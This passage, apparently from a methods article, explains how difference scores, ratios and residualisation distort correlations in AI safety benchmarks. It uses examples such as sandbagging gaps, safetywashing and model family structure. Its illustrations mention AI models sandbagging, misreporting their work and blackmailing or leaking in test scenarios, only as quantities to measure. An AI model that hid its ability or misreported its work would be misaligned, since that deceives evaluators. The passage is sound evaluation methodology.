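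Chong and colleagues replied in 2023 that the "random" recovery was not random, because the simulation didn't let any patient get worse or exceed the maximum score. Patients who started lower could gain more, and this constraint alone produced the pattern. They regard such limits as a fact about recovery, since people generally don't regain more than they lost, so they argue that coupling between true scores doesn't invalidate the regression. But they call the rule less groundbreaking than researchers had thought, because regressing final scores on first scores gives the same information.

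A correlation of −0.95 does not prove proportional recovery or mean that doctors can predict outcomes almost perfectly, as the critics rightly argued. By Goldsmith and colleagues' own figures, the rule explained 35 to 56 percent of the variation in final scores. But the defenders were right that the relationship in these data is more than an artefact of subtraction, and they had evidence against the simplest ceiling explanation. The rule also does not fit every dataset. In a combined group of 76 patients from another study, Hope and colleagues calculated a correlation of only −0.05 between first score and change, which suggests a roughly constant gain.

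Researchers still use the rule. *Predictive value of motor-evoked potentials for upper limb functional outcomes* describes recovery of about 70 percent as well validated and scores each patient by dividing the points gained by the points lost. The first score is subtracted in both the numerator and the denominator of this ratio, so changing it changes both. On a scale with a maximum of 66, a patient who moves from 60 to 64 has recovered 67 percent of the lost points, but if the first score had been 62, the figure would be 50 percent.

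### Safety benchmarks that must not track capability

One widely used check compares a safety benchmark's correlation with capability to a fixed threshold rather than to an expected null value. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They tested 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and combined the results into one capability score, the weighted sum that varied most across models, which captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

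They called correlations below 0.40 low, and recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability and try to measure something separate from it. About half of the benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA and 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge. It ranged from −0.28 to −0.43 for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, and was −0.67 for avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

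The criterion is one-sided, so a benchmark with a strong negative correlation passes because a developer can't improve the score just by building a more capable model. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used these results to choose nine "safetywashing-proof" benchmarks, including one for sycophancy that is proof against this kind of misrepresentation but far from independent of capability.

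A difference score can pass or fail simply because one of its components varies more than the other. Suppose two scores, with standard deviations of 12 and 8, each correlate at 0.8 with a separate capability score. The less variable score minus the more variable one then correlates with capability at −0.43, and the reverse subtraction gives +0.43. In a warning-note test where the plain score varies more, a safer model has a higher warning-note score relative to its plain score, so the metric correlates at −0.43 and passes. In an elicitation test where the elicited scores bunch near the ceiling, the ordinary score varies more. A safer model has a higher ordinary score relative to its elicited score, so the metric correlates at +0.43 and fails. With equal spreads, both metrics would correlate at zero and pass.

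The difference between two capability benchmarks would also have zero correlation with capability if both had the same spread and the same correlation with capability. It would pass the test without measuring safety. MASK honesty minus accuracy, which correlates at −0.95 with accuracy, would probably pass too. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't necessarily make a benchmark good.

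If the capability score includes the baseline, measurement error also affects the verdict. Suppose no model sandbags, and evaluators use the ordinary score as the only measure of capability. In an elicitation test with 100 separate questions per condition, the safety score for the closely matched models in the earlier example would correlate with capability at +0.50, so it would fail. With 400 questions per condition, the correlation would drop to +0.32 and the safety score would pass.

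Subtraction does work in one of Ren and colleagues' own examples. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches reality, correlated with accuracy at 0.96. It is the sum of a calibration error and a "refinement" term that depends on accuracy. A model that is 90 percent accurate and always 90 percent confident has no calibration error, and neither does one that is 60 percent accurate and always 60 percent confident. But their refinement terms are 0.09 and 0.24, so the first model has the better Brier score. Subtracting the refinement term and taking the square root gives a measure that correlated with accuracy at only 0.20. This works because the refinement term, unlike accuracy in an honesty score, is an exact part of the score it is subtracted from.

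Capability can also affect a safety score that involves no subtraction. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined AgentHarm, which tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful tasks. AgentHarm scores how much of each task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest, but it had the second-lowest score on difficult science questions. It may have tried some of the harmful tasks and failed, which would lower the benchmark's correlation with capability and help the benchmark pass.

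Two safety scores can also share a scoring method. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Benchmarks scored by another language model were especially similar to each other. When two safety metrics use the same judge, their expected null correlation may therefore be above zero even if their formulas share no terms.

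### Small samples and related models

Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety that disappeared when they added more models. Among their first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' work (rank correlation −0.64). The correlation was +0.02 with 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

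A correlation near zero is just as uncertain. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and concludes that capability is largely "decoupled" from safety. With twelve independent models, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.10 would run from about −0.50 to +0.64. The conclusion also depends on treating LMArena scores as a measure of capability, but Ren and colleagues had classed LMArena as an alignment benchmark.

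These calculations assume that the models are independent, which is rarely true. Of the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*, eight are Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes and three are Llama 2 models of different sizes. Models in a family share much of their training, so they tend to score similarly on both measures. If family accounted for 70 percent of the variance in both capability and the gap, twenty models in four families of five would provide about as much information about the correlation as seven unrelated models. The correlation needed for significance at the 5 percent level would rise from 0.44 to about 0.75.

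Desai and colleagues resample whole families instead of single models when they calculate intervals, and Wang and colleagues do the same with developers. When Wang and colleagues removed one developer at a time, their correlation of +0.02 ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. They also found that capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios across 21 models, but at only −0.16 across 40 models. Within each developer's models, the correlation averaged −0.14. Much of a correlation across the whole industry can come from differences between companies, which may train their models differently for reasons unrelated to capability.

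If every model has the same true gap, the simulation described earlier doesn't account for similarities between models in the same family, because only measurement error varies, and it is independent even within a family. To account for families, the evaluator can draw a different true gap for each family and assign it to all the family's members. This may change the average correlation little, but it will widen the range of results that chance can produce.

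## Modelling the two component scores instead of their difference

An analyst can often avoid a coupled correlation by keeping the two component scores separate. How to do this depends on whether the difference is a predictor, as when an evaluator expects the sandbagging gap to forecast some other behaviour, or an outcome, as when an evaluator asks which models have large gaps. If someone only wants to know how many points one model loses under the warning note, X − Y is the answer, and publishing X and Y beside it lets other people fit the regressions below.

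### When the difference is a predictor

Suppose an evaluator suspects that models with large sandbagging gaps also misreport their work in ordinary use. Let Z be each model's rate of misreporting. The usual regression is

Z = b0 + b1(X − Y)

where b1 is the expected rise in Z for each extra point of gap. Edwards, in *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology*, multiplies out the bracket:

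Z = b0 + b1X − b1Y

Using the gap therefore forces the two scores to have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. Edwards treats this as a hypothesis to test. The analyst gives each score its own coefficient,

Z = b0 + b1X + b2Y

and tests whether b2 = −b1. If misreporting really follows the gap, b1 will be positive and b2 about equally negative. If it simply rises with capability, b1 will be positive and b2 close to zero. A regression on the gap alone can't separate these cases. When X and Y have equal spread and correlate at 0.8, a Z that depends entirely on X still correlates with the gap at 0.32.

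In the earlier paper, Edwards advises against going back to the difference even if the data fit the constraint, because the regression with two coefficients already contains the answer. Edwards also reports that, in a study of actual and desired job attributes, dropping such constraints nearly tripled the explained variance in job satisfaction on average. Extra coefficients always raise the explained variance a little, so the increase needs a significance test.

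In *Beyond Difference Scores*, Visser, Pat-el and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in a sample of 135 adults, using the theory that people suffer when their explicit and implicit self-esteem differ. People report their explicit self-esteem in a questionnaire, and psychologists infer implicit self-esteem from reaction times in a word-sorting task. The difference is implicit minus explicit, and both scores are in standard deviations.

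| Outcome | Coefficient of the difference | Variance explained | Coefficient of explicit | Coefficient of implicit | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.339 | 22.4% | −0.660 | 0.019 | 43.5% |
| Anxiety | 0.340 | 22.6% | −0.591 | 0.089 | 35.5% |
| Aggression | 0.115 | 2.6% | −0.266 | −0.037 | 7.3% |

When the difference is the only predictor, it seems to explain 22 percent of the variance in depression. When both components are in the model, the explained variance almost doubles, and explicit self-esteem accounts for nearly all of it. Coupling would produce the result for the difference. The two kinds of self-esteem were practically unrelated (r = 0.01), so their difference correlates with each at about 0.71 in absolute value. Explicit self-esteem correlates with depression at about −0.66. Multiplying the sizes of these two correlations gives 0.47, and squaring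 that gives 0.22, the entire 22 percent. Visser and colleagues point out that the difference score would suggest therapy to bring the two kinds of self-esteem into line, whereas the component model suggests raising explicit self-esteem.

A half-measure is to keep the gap and add capability as a control. McCormick and Bauer, in *How Should We Model the Effect of “Change”*, show that any two of X, Y and their difference give the same predictions, but that the coefficient of the difference depends on which score accompanies it. Suppose the true relation is Z = 0.6X + 0.2Y. An evaluator who enters the gap with X gets

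Z = 0.8X − 0.2(X − Y)

and reports that models with larger gaps misreport less. Another evaluator enters the gap with Y, gets

Z = 0.8Y + 0.6(X − Y)

and reports the opposite. Both equations are correct. The first evaluator's −0.2 is just the coefficient of Y with its sign reversed, and the second's 0.6 is the coefficient of X. McCormick and Bauer conclude that a change score should never be the only form in which a repeatedly measured predictor enters a model.

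### Squared and product terms

A straight-line model is not enough if the claim is that any mismatch matters, whichever score is higher. An analyst might then use (X − Y)² as the predictor, which equals X² − 2XY + Y². The unconstrained version is

Z = b0 + b1X + b2Y + b3X² + b4XY + b5Y²

The squared difference is a special case in which b1 and b2 are zero, b3 equals b5, and b4 is −2 times b3. For an absolute difference, such as the Safety Validity Gap that Nayan and colleagues used, Edwards uses a different expansion with a variable that marks whether X is above or below Y, so that the coefficients can differ between the two cases. The regression also needs product and squared terms if the effect of a gap depends on the level of the scores, for example if a 10-point gap matters more in a strong model than in a weak one.

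The fitted equation describes a surface, with X and Y as the horizontal axes and Z as the height. After the analyst subtracts the midpoint of the scale from both scores (50 for percentages), the two most useful lines for reading the surface are Y = X and Y = −X. Along Y = X the scores are equal, and the surface has slope b1 + b2 at the centre and curvature b3 + b4 + b5. Along Y = −X the scores move apart with distance from the centre, where the slope is b1 − b2, and the curvature is b3 − b4 + b5. If only the mismatch matters, the surface is flat along Y = X.

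Edwards gives an example with 358 job seekers, who rated the variety in a job they had been interviewed for (X), the variety they wanted (Y) and their satisfaction with the job (Z):

Z = 5.628 + 0.314X − 0.118Y − 0.145X² + 0.299XY − 0.102Y²

Along Y = −X the curvature is −0.546, so satisfaction falls off when the job and the wish are far apart. This much agrees with a squared difference. But the slope along Y = X is 0.196, so people who wanted and got a lot of variety were more satisfied than people who wanted and got little. A squared difference would have given both groups the same satisfaction. The peak along Y = −X also isn't at zero mismatch. The coefficients put it at X = 0.4 and Y = −0.4, where the job offers 0.8 points more variety than the person wants. (Edwards puts the excess at about 0.5.)

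Claims about the size of a mismatch can fail in the same way as claims about its direction. *Identity in interaction* compared people's momentary view of themselves with how they thought others saw them. A larger discrepancy was associated with lower mood (coefficient −0.18), but when the model also included both appraisals, the coefficient shrank to −0.02 and was no longer significant. People were in a better mood when they thought well of themselves (0.30) and when they believed others thought well of them (0.09).

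A fitted curved surface can be misleading near its edges. In the self-esteem study, the surface for depression reaches its lowest point where explicit self-esteem is 1.78 standard deviations above average, but nobody in the sample scored above 1.71, so the apparent rise in depression beyond that point is extrapolation. Squaring the scores also gives outliers more influence, so one unusual AI model could change the shape of the whole surface.

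### Claims about the discrepancy itself

An analyst can't drop the discrepancy when the claim is about it. One such claim is that users trust overconfident models more, where overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018) developed their method in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test* for the same question about people, which is whether those who overestimate their own ability are happier. The example below adapts their invented one, replacing the four people with four models and happiness with trust.

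| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Trust is exactly twice confidence, and accuracy has no effect on trust. Overconfidence still correlates with trust at 0.38, but users trust model D less than model C even though model D is much more overconfident.

Condition-based regression fits trust = b0 + b1(confidence) + b2(accuracy). The claim that overconfidence increases trust requires b1 to be positive, so that among equally accurate models the more confident one gets more trust. It also requires b2 to be negative, so that among equally confident models the less accurate one gets more trust. In the table b1 is 2 and b2 is 0, so the claim fails. Users trust more confident models more, regardless of accuracy.

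An equivalent version needs only one significance test. The analyst calculates |b1 − b2| − |b1 + b2|, which is positive only if the coefficients have opposite signs, and then equals twice the one that is smaller in absolute value. If this quantity is significantly above zero and b1 is larger than b2, both conditions hold. This requirement is looser than Edwards's constraint, because coefficients of 0.6 and −0.2 would meet the requirement even though the two scores don't have equal and opposite effects.

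Krueger, Heck and Asendorpf objected in 2017 that b1 − b2 goes up whenever b1 does, so the method would confuse self-enhancement with a merely positive self-view, just as a difference score does. Humberg and colleagues correctly reply that the test also requires b2 to be negative, so coefficients of 5 and 3 fail even though their difference is positive. In *Enhanced versus simply positive*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018) applied the method to three studies with 566 people in total. The results suggested that many supposed effects of self-enhancement were effects of a positive self-view alone.

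The method can indicate that overconfidence increases trust even when more accurate models get more trust overall. Suppose confidence and accuracy correlate at 0.8, all variables are in standard deviations, b1 is 0.6 and b2 is −0.2. The signs of b1 and b2 indicate that overconfidence increases trust, but accuracy still correlates with trust at −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = +0.28, because accurate models also tend to be confident. A report of such a result should also give the simple correlations, or readers may conclude that users prefer inaccurate models.

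### When the difference is the outcome

Splitting the difference works differently when it is the outcome. Suppose a regression of Y on X gives

Y = b0 + 0.8X + error

Subtracting X from both sides gives

Y − X = b0 − 0.2X + error

Both equations have the same errors for individual models and the same standard error for the slope. Newsom (2023), in *Longitudinal Regression Approaches*, gives the general rule that the baseline's coefficient falls by exactly 1 and everything else stays the same. Testing whether −0.2 differs from 0 is therefore the same as testing whether 0.8 differs from 1.

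The regression of Y on X is still the better one to report, because its intercept and slope are easier to match to an explanation. With perfect measurement, three possible effects of a warning note would look like this:

| Effect of the note | Intercept | Slope of Y on X | Slope of Y − X on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model loses 10 points | −10 | 1 | 0 |
| Every model loses one fifth of its score | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
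| Every model guesses among four options | 25 | 0 | −1 |

But rewriting the regression doesn't remove measurement error. For the closely matched models in the earlier examples, whose true plain scores average 50, X has a reliability of 0.8 with 400 separate questions per condition. If every model truly loses 10 points, the expected line is Y = 40 + 0.8(X − 50), which simplifies to Y = 0.8X, the same line as for a loss of one fifth. Distinguishing a fixed loss from a proportional one requires correcting for the unreliable baseline.

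### Lord's paradox

Analysts often want to know whether some other property, such as the type of training, predicts the change. They can compare the raw changes or regress Y on both the property and X, which adjusts for the baseline. In 1967 Frederic Lord pointed out that the two analyses can disagree, a problem now called Lord's paradox.

Suppose reasoning models average 70 points without the warning note and ordinary models average 50. The note has no effect, so each group's average is the same with it, and an analysis of change shows no difference between the groups. Suppose also that half of the variance in X within each group is error, so the slope of Y on X is 0.5. A reasoning model that scores 60 without the note is 10 points below its group's average, and its expected score with the note is 65. An ordinary model that also scores 60 is 10 points above its group's average, and its expected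 score is 55. The adjusted analysis therefore gives reasoning models a 10-point advantage under the note over ordinary models with the same baseline.

The adjusted difference between two groups is

(difference in Y) − b × (difference in X)

where b is the slope within the groups. An analysis of change uses the same formula with b fixed at 1. In the example, these are 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 10 and 20 − 20 = 0. The two methods agree if b is 1 or if the groups start level, as they do on average when researchers assign models to groups at random.

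Newsom regards neither analysis as incorrect, because they address different questions. The analysis of change shows whose scores rise or fall. The adjusted analysis compares models with the same baseline to see whether they end up with different scores. Newsom considers it better suited to questions about causes because it controls for existing differences. In the example, though, the adjustment multiplies the 20-point baseline difference between the groups by a slope of 0.5, so it removes only 10 points. The analysis of change is the natural choice for testing a claim that reasoning models lose more points under a warning note.

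Adjusting for the baseline is right when the measured baseline determined which group a model joined. Suppose a developer gives extra safety training to the checkpoints with the lowest measured safety scores, and these start 10 points below the rest. If the reliability is 0.5 and the training has no effect, they will be only 5 points behind on a second test. An analysis of change gives a training effect of 5 points, while the adjusted analysis gives the correct effect, −5 − 0.5 × (−10) = 0.

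Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, simulated what happens when groups or predictors differ beforehand. For each of 303 combinations of settings, they gave 10,000 virtual people a predictor, a true ability that was related to it and never changed, and two noisy measurements of that ability. When they adjusted for the first measurement, the predictor usually seemed to affect the change, especially when it was strongly related to true ability. False effects were much rarer without the adjustment.

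More reliable measurement did not solve the problem in their simulations, even though the false effect comes from measurement error. This is partly because the simulations measured the effect in standard deviations of the change. If the predictor correlates at 0.8 with true ability, raising the correlation between the two measurements from 0.49 to 0.81 reduces the false effect from 0.42 to 0.28 standard deviations of the score. But the changes also become smaller, so the false effect grows slightly, from 0.41 to 0.46, when measured in standard deviations of the change.

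Sorjonen and colleagues then reanalysed data on 563 adolescents and young adults who took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about a year and a half apart. The original researchers had adjusted for baseline reasoning and found that a larger vocabulary predicted faster growth in reasoning, with a standardised effect of 0.203. However, vocabulary correlated at 0.374 with baseline reasoning, which had an effect of −0.602 on growth. The total relation between vocabulary and growth was therefore 0.203 + 0.374 × (−0.602) = −0.022, which is close to zero. This removes one piece of evidence for the theory that the two abilities help each other develop, but it doesn't refute the theory. A later study with three rounds of testing found a positive association without adjusting for the baseline.

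They also recommend running the analysis backwards, predicting the first score from the second and the same predictor. The sign of the predictor's effect on the change should reverse if the predictor really raises later scores, but will stay the same if the pattern comes from regression to the mean. This check suits AI evaluations because a plain test and a test with a warning note have no natural order. For the reasoning models above, the reversed calculation is also 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 10. The models would seem to score higher than expected both with the note and without it, which can't both be effects of the note. The simulations contained no true effects, so they can't show how well the check works when a real effect and an artefact occur together.

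### Ratios

The same approach works for ratios such as the relative alignment tax and the jailbreak tax. In *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, Kronmal (1993) examined regressions with a ratio as the outcome or a predictor, and advised analysts to model the numerator and enter the denominator as a separate predictor. For the jailbreak tax, the outcome would be accuracy under the jailbreak, Y, and the original accuracy, X, would be a predictor.

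A regression with a ratio as its outcome contains hidden assumptions, much as a regression on a difference does. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether newer models keep more of their accuracy under attack, and fits

Y/X = b0 + b1(release date)

Multiplying by X gives

Y = b0X + b1(release date × X)

This equation has no constant term, so it implies that a model with zero baseline accuracy would also score zero under attack. That is false on a four-option test, where guessing gives 25 percent. Suppose a jailbreak removes 40 percent of every model's accuracy above chance, regardless of release date. Then Y = 25 + 0.6(X − 25), or 10 + 0.6X. Because of the guessing floor, models with higher baselines again have a larger tax. If newer models have higher baselines, a later release date will therefore seem to increase the tax. Kronmal warned that dividing only the outcome by one predictor distorts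 the coefficients of the others in this way. In a regression of Y on X and release date, the coefficient of release date would be zero.

### Residualised scores

A residualised score is what remains of one score after regression removes the part that another score predicts. To residualise a safety score on capability, the analyst fits a line predicting safety from capability across models and keeps each model's distance above or below it. As McCormick and Bauer note, a difference score does the same thing with the slope fixed at 1. Residualising estimates the slope from the data, so it avoids poor fits such as honesty minus accuracy, which assumes a slope of 1 although the best-fitting slope was negative.

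Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (a POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions under incomplete information), used residuals to check whether a new measure captured anything besides capability. They tested how well 14 models find out what a user with a vague request wants in shopping, professional work and computer tasks. After the conversation, each model ranked 15 candidate tasks, and its score depended on how high it placed the right one. Capability explained 43 percent of the variation between models in professional work and 50 percent in computer tasks. A component unrelated to capability explained another 39 percent in each, although the evidence for it was weaker in professional work.

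Dai and colleagues then asked whether the same models did well in all three settings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when several rankings agree perfectly, was 0.62. After they removed capability from the ranks in each setting, it was 0.58 (p = 0.017). The baseline for both values is one third, the expected W for three unrelated rankings, rather than zero. The values correspond to average rank correlations between settings of 0.43 and 0.37, so the agreement is moderate and capability accounts for little of it.

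That supports their conclusion that the measure captures something besides capability, but residualising removes only the capability that the chosen benchmark measures. In the shopping setting, all 14 models scored between 81.1 and 88.4 percent on the capability test. Scores this similar are a poor measure of any broader ability that might help models in all three settings, so some of the remaining agreement could come from that ability.

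Because of how it is calculated, a residualised score has a correlation of exactly zero with capability in the models used to fit the line, so a developer can't cite that zero as evidence that a safety benchmark is independent of capability. Residualising can also shrink the estimated effect of a third variable. Suppose Z affects a safety score and correlates at 0.8 with capability. Regressing the residualised safety score on Z gives only 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, of the true effect, because the analyst has removed capability from the safety score but not from Z. Regressing the original safety score on both capability and Z gives the full effect.

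The most serious objection to residualising applies when capability causes the trait. Suppose the rate of hidden misbehaviour rises by 5 points for every 10 points of capability, because more capable models find more opportunities. Model A has a capability of 40 and misbehaves in 5 percent of cases, as the regression line predicts. Model B has a capability of 80 and misbehaves in 20 percent of cases, where the line predicts 25. After residualising, B looks safer than A, although it misbehaves four times as often. The residual may suit someone comparing training methods, since B does behave better than other models of similar capability, but someone deciding which model to deploy needs the raw rate.

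Residualising can remove some of the behaviour under study. If models sandbag on the ordinary test and the evaluator uses that test to measure capability, sandbagging has already lowered the capability score. Adjusting for that score then removes some of the effect the evaluator was looking for.

### Few models and correlated components

Estimating separate coefficients requires more data, and AI evaluations rarely include many models. The full curved surface has five coefficients and a constant, so twenty models leave 14 degrees of freedom for estimating the error, and effectively fewer if the models come from a handful of families. Edwards accepts that his method needs larger samples, but replies that a difference score saves data only by imposing constraints that are usually false. With twenty models, the data can support little more than a straight-line regression on X and Y.

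Strong correlation between X and Y makes their coefficients less precise. Statisticians measure this with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between X and Y. Humberg and colleagues expect few problems in their field, where self-ratings of intelligence correlate at only about 0.3 with test scores and the factor is 1.1. Two runs of an AI benchmark may correlate at 0.8 or 0.95, which gives factors of 2.8 and 10. With twenty models, a correlation of 0.8, standardized variables and a residual standard deviation of 0.8, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.31. If the true coefficient were 0.5, its estimate would be non-significant more than half the time.

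When there are few models, failing to reject b2 = −b1 is weak support for a difference score. Reporting the confidence interval for b1 + b2 helps because it shows how far the coefficients could be from equal and opposite.

Going back to the difference alone would not recover the lost precision. Let M be the average of X and Y. The regression on X and Y is equivalent to

Z = b0 + (b1 + b2)M + ½(b1 − b2)(X − Y)

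As in Oldham's test, M and the gap are uncorrelated if the two scores have equal variance, so adding M uses one more degree of freedom but does not otherwise make the estimate for the gap less precise. The estimate is imprecise because the gap varies little when the scores are highly correlated, which is equally true when the gap is the only predictor. This form also makes it easy to test Edwards's constraint, which holds exactly when the coefficient of M is zero.

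## Removing measurement error that two scores share

Keeping X and Y as separate variables in a regression does not remove the error in either score. An evaluator has to know how large the error is to remove it, and usually can't estimate its size from a single score per model in each condition.

### Estimating the reliability of a benchmark score

The reliability of a score is the correlation we would expect between two independent, equally precise measurements of the same models. Evaluators can estimate it by rerunning the same questions, splitting one test into halves, or using two different sets of questions. The estimates can differ a lot because each method detects different errors.

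Repeated runs show how much scores vary because of randomness in the answers. They are useful even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove this randomness. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that rounding in arithmetic can still differ between runs, and that providers update models without notice.

Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80 percent of the problems. For the median model, randomness in the answers made up only about a quarter of the error variance of a single run, and the rest came from the choice of problems. Unlimited repetition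 would therefore narrow that model's confidence interval by at most 14 percent.

But the part of this luck that all the models share doesn't affect a correlation across them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions, which cancelled the shared part. The noise from the answers was usually larger than the remaining noise from the questions. Repeated runs therefore probably help correlations across models more than the 14 percent suggests.

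Splitting a test in half detects both kinds of luck. Because each half has only half the questions, the correlation r between the halves underestimates the full test's reliability, and the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for this. In the constant-gap example with 100 questions, two halves of 50 would correlate at 0.33, and the formula gives the correct reliability of 0.67/1.33, or 0.50. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports split-half reliabilities between 0.927 and 0.995 for a self-report questionnaire, and correlations of at least 0.965 between runs. It stresses that the agreement between runs applies to these 25 models and doesn't show that the questionnaire would work the same way on others.

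Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark has public and private questions, and net scores on the two sets correlate at 0.991 across 86 models. If the two sets are equally precise, a score from either one has a reliability of 0.991. The models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions on average, so there is no general sign that they had memorised them.

This figure misses any error that affects both sets. If the instructions suit one developer's models, or the grading model is lenient towards their style, those models score higher on both the public and private questions, and the correlation includes this rise as if it were a real difference. Such errors can be large. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, used language models to grade how appropriate language learners' replies were. Repeated gradings with the same prompt and model agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but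 reliability was only 0.74 when the choice of prompt and grading model also counted as error. Adding more runs improved reliability least.

The reliability of 0.991 also applies only to the net score, and only to a group of models as varied as these 86. If their net scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the error variance is 0.009 × 625, or about 5.6. Among leading models whose true net scores have a standard deviation of 5, the same test would have a reliability of 25/(25 + 5.6), or 0.82.

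### The reliability of a difference

If X and Y have equal variances and independent errors, the reliability of their difference is

(mean reliability of X and Y − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between X and Y. Two scores with a reliability of 0.90 that correlate at 0.80 therefore have a difference with a reliability of 0.10/0.20, or 0.50. To see why, give each score a variance of 100, of which 10 is error. The variance of the difference is 100 + 100 − 160 = 40. The errors contribute 20 of this, so only half is real. Subtraction has removed most of the real variance, because the two scores share it, but none of the error.

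When both conditions use the same questions, their scores share some error, and this formula can give a reliability that is far too low. Suppose that 6.4 of the 10 units of error variance come from the choice of questions and are identical in both conditions. The correlation between X and Y rises from 0.80 to 0.864, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.26. But the shared error cancels in the subtraction, leaving a variance of 27.2, of which 20 is real, so the true reliability is 0.74. The formula gives this value if the evaluator uses the reliability from repeated runs on the same questions, which is 0.964 here because the shared part isn't treated as error.

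Evaluators with question-level results can also estimate the reliability of the difference directly. In simulations of tests before and after treatment, *Estimating Difference-Score Reliability in Pretest–Posttest Settings* found that a method based on individual items was less biased and more precise than the traditional formula.

### The dispute over difference scores

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such numbers rule out difference scores. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, concluded that difference scores are rarely useful, mainly because they are systematically related to the random error in their components. They would compare treatments by analysing the final score, adjusting for the starting score, and would find out who gains most by regressing the final score on the true starting score. When a difference is meant to represent a concept,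 such as self-satisfaction, they saw little reason to fix the weight of the subtracted score at 1, which is also Edwards's objection. They allowed a kind of gain score only for identifying individuals who had done unexpectedly well or badly, and even then preferred an estimated residual to the raw difference.

Zumbo (1999) defended difference scores against such criticism in *The simple difference score as an inherently poor measure of change*. Williams and Zimmerman had set out the algebra for this defence in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996). They showed that critics usually assumed the two scores had equal spreads and equal reliabilities, which makes differences look as unreliable as possible. But an effective treatment often changes the spread. In one of their examples, the second score has ten times the standard deviation of the first and a reliability of 0.90, and the difference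 has a reliability of 0.89.

The difference in this example is reliable because it is almost the same measurement as the second score, with which it correlates at 0.995. A sandbagging gap can be reliable for the same reason. If a warning note makes every model guess, the gap is nearly as reliable as the plain score, but it doesn't show which models are more inclined to hide their ability.

A better argument for difference scores is that true changes may vary widely. The course notes *Critique of Difference Scores* point out that the reliability of a difference depends on how much the true changes vary. With 100 separate questions per condition and accuracy near 50 percent, measurement error adds 50 to the gap's variance. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap's reliability is 25/75, or 0.33. If some models lose 40 points and others lose none, giving a standard deviation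 of 20, the reliability rises to 400/450, or 0.89. The shared error then matters much less. For closely matched models whose true gaps are unrelated to ability, it produces a correlation of only 0.17 between the gap and the plain score.

The evaluator also doesn't need a reliable gap to measure an average change. Suppose the note lowers every model's true score by exactly 10 points. The gap then has zero reliability, because all the differences in the gap between models are error. But with twenty models, the average gap has a standard error of only 1.6 points, so the evaluator can be confident that the note lowers scores. According to *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power* (1989), this is correct, but the reliabilities of the two component scores still affect the power of the test.

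Zumbo's side is right about average effects, and about comparisons between models when true gaps vary much more than the error does. Cronbach and Furby are right about most correlations in AI safety, where researchers want to know which models have larger gaps and the two scores correlate strongly. Their objection to relating a gap to its own baseline holds even when the gap is reliable.

### Using a separate sample for the baseline

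The simplest way to remove shared error is to measure the baseline twice. The evaluator uses one plain score, X₁, to measure capability and a second, X₂, to calculate the gap X₂ − Y. Luck that raises X₁ then no longer raises the gap. If every model has the same true gap, the expected correlation between X₁ and the measured gap is zero, even if the tests are short.

A separate baseline does not remove coupling through real differences, including the correlation of 0.71 for unrelated true scores with equal spread. In the earlier example where every model loses one fifth of its score, a separate baseline lowers the expected correlation from 0.59 to 0.39 with 1,000 questions per condition. The remaining 0.39 reflects real differences in how many points the models lose.

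Using a separate baseline also reduces precision. Suppose the true gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points and correlate at 0.6 with true ability, and the evaluator has 100 plain questions and 100 different ones with the note. Using all the plain questions to measure both ability and the gap gives an expected correlation of 0.65, which is close to the truth only because shared error offsets the weakening effect of noise. Splitting the plain questions into two sets of 50, one for each measure, gives 0.17, and a correlation that small needs about 130 models to be significant at the 5 percent level. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities restores 0.6 on average, but also multiplies the sampling error by about 3.5.

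Chiolero and colleagues found the same weakening in their simulated children. They also warn that two baseline measurements taken close together may have correlated errors, which would leave some of the bias in place. In an AI evaluation, this could happen if both plain tests use the same unusual prompt or the same biased judge.

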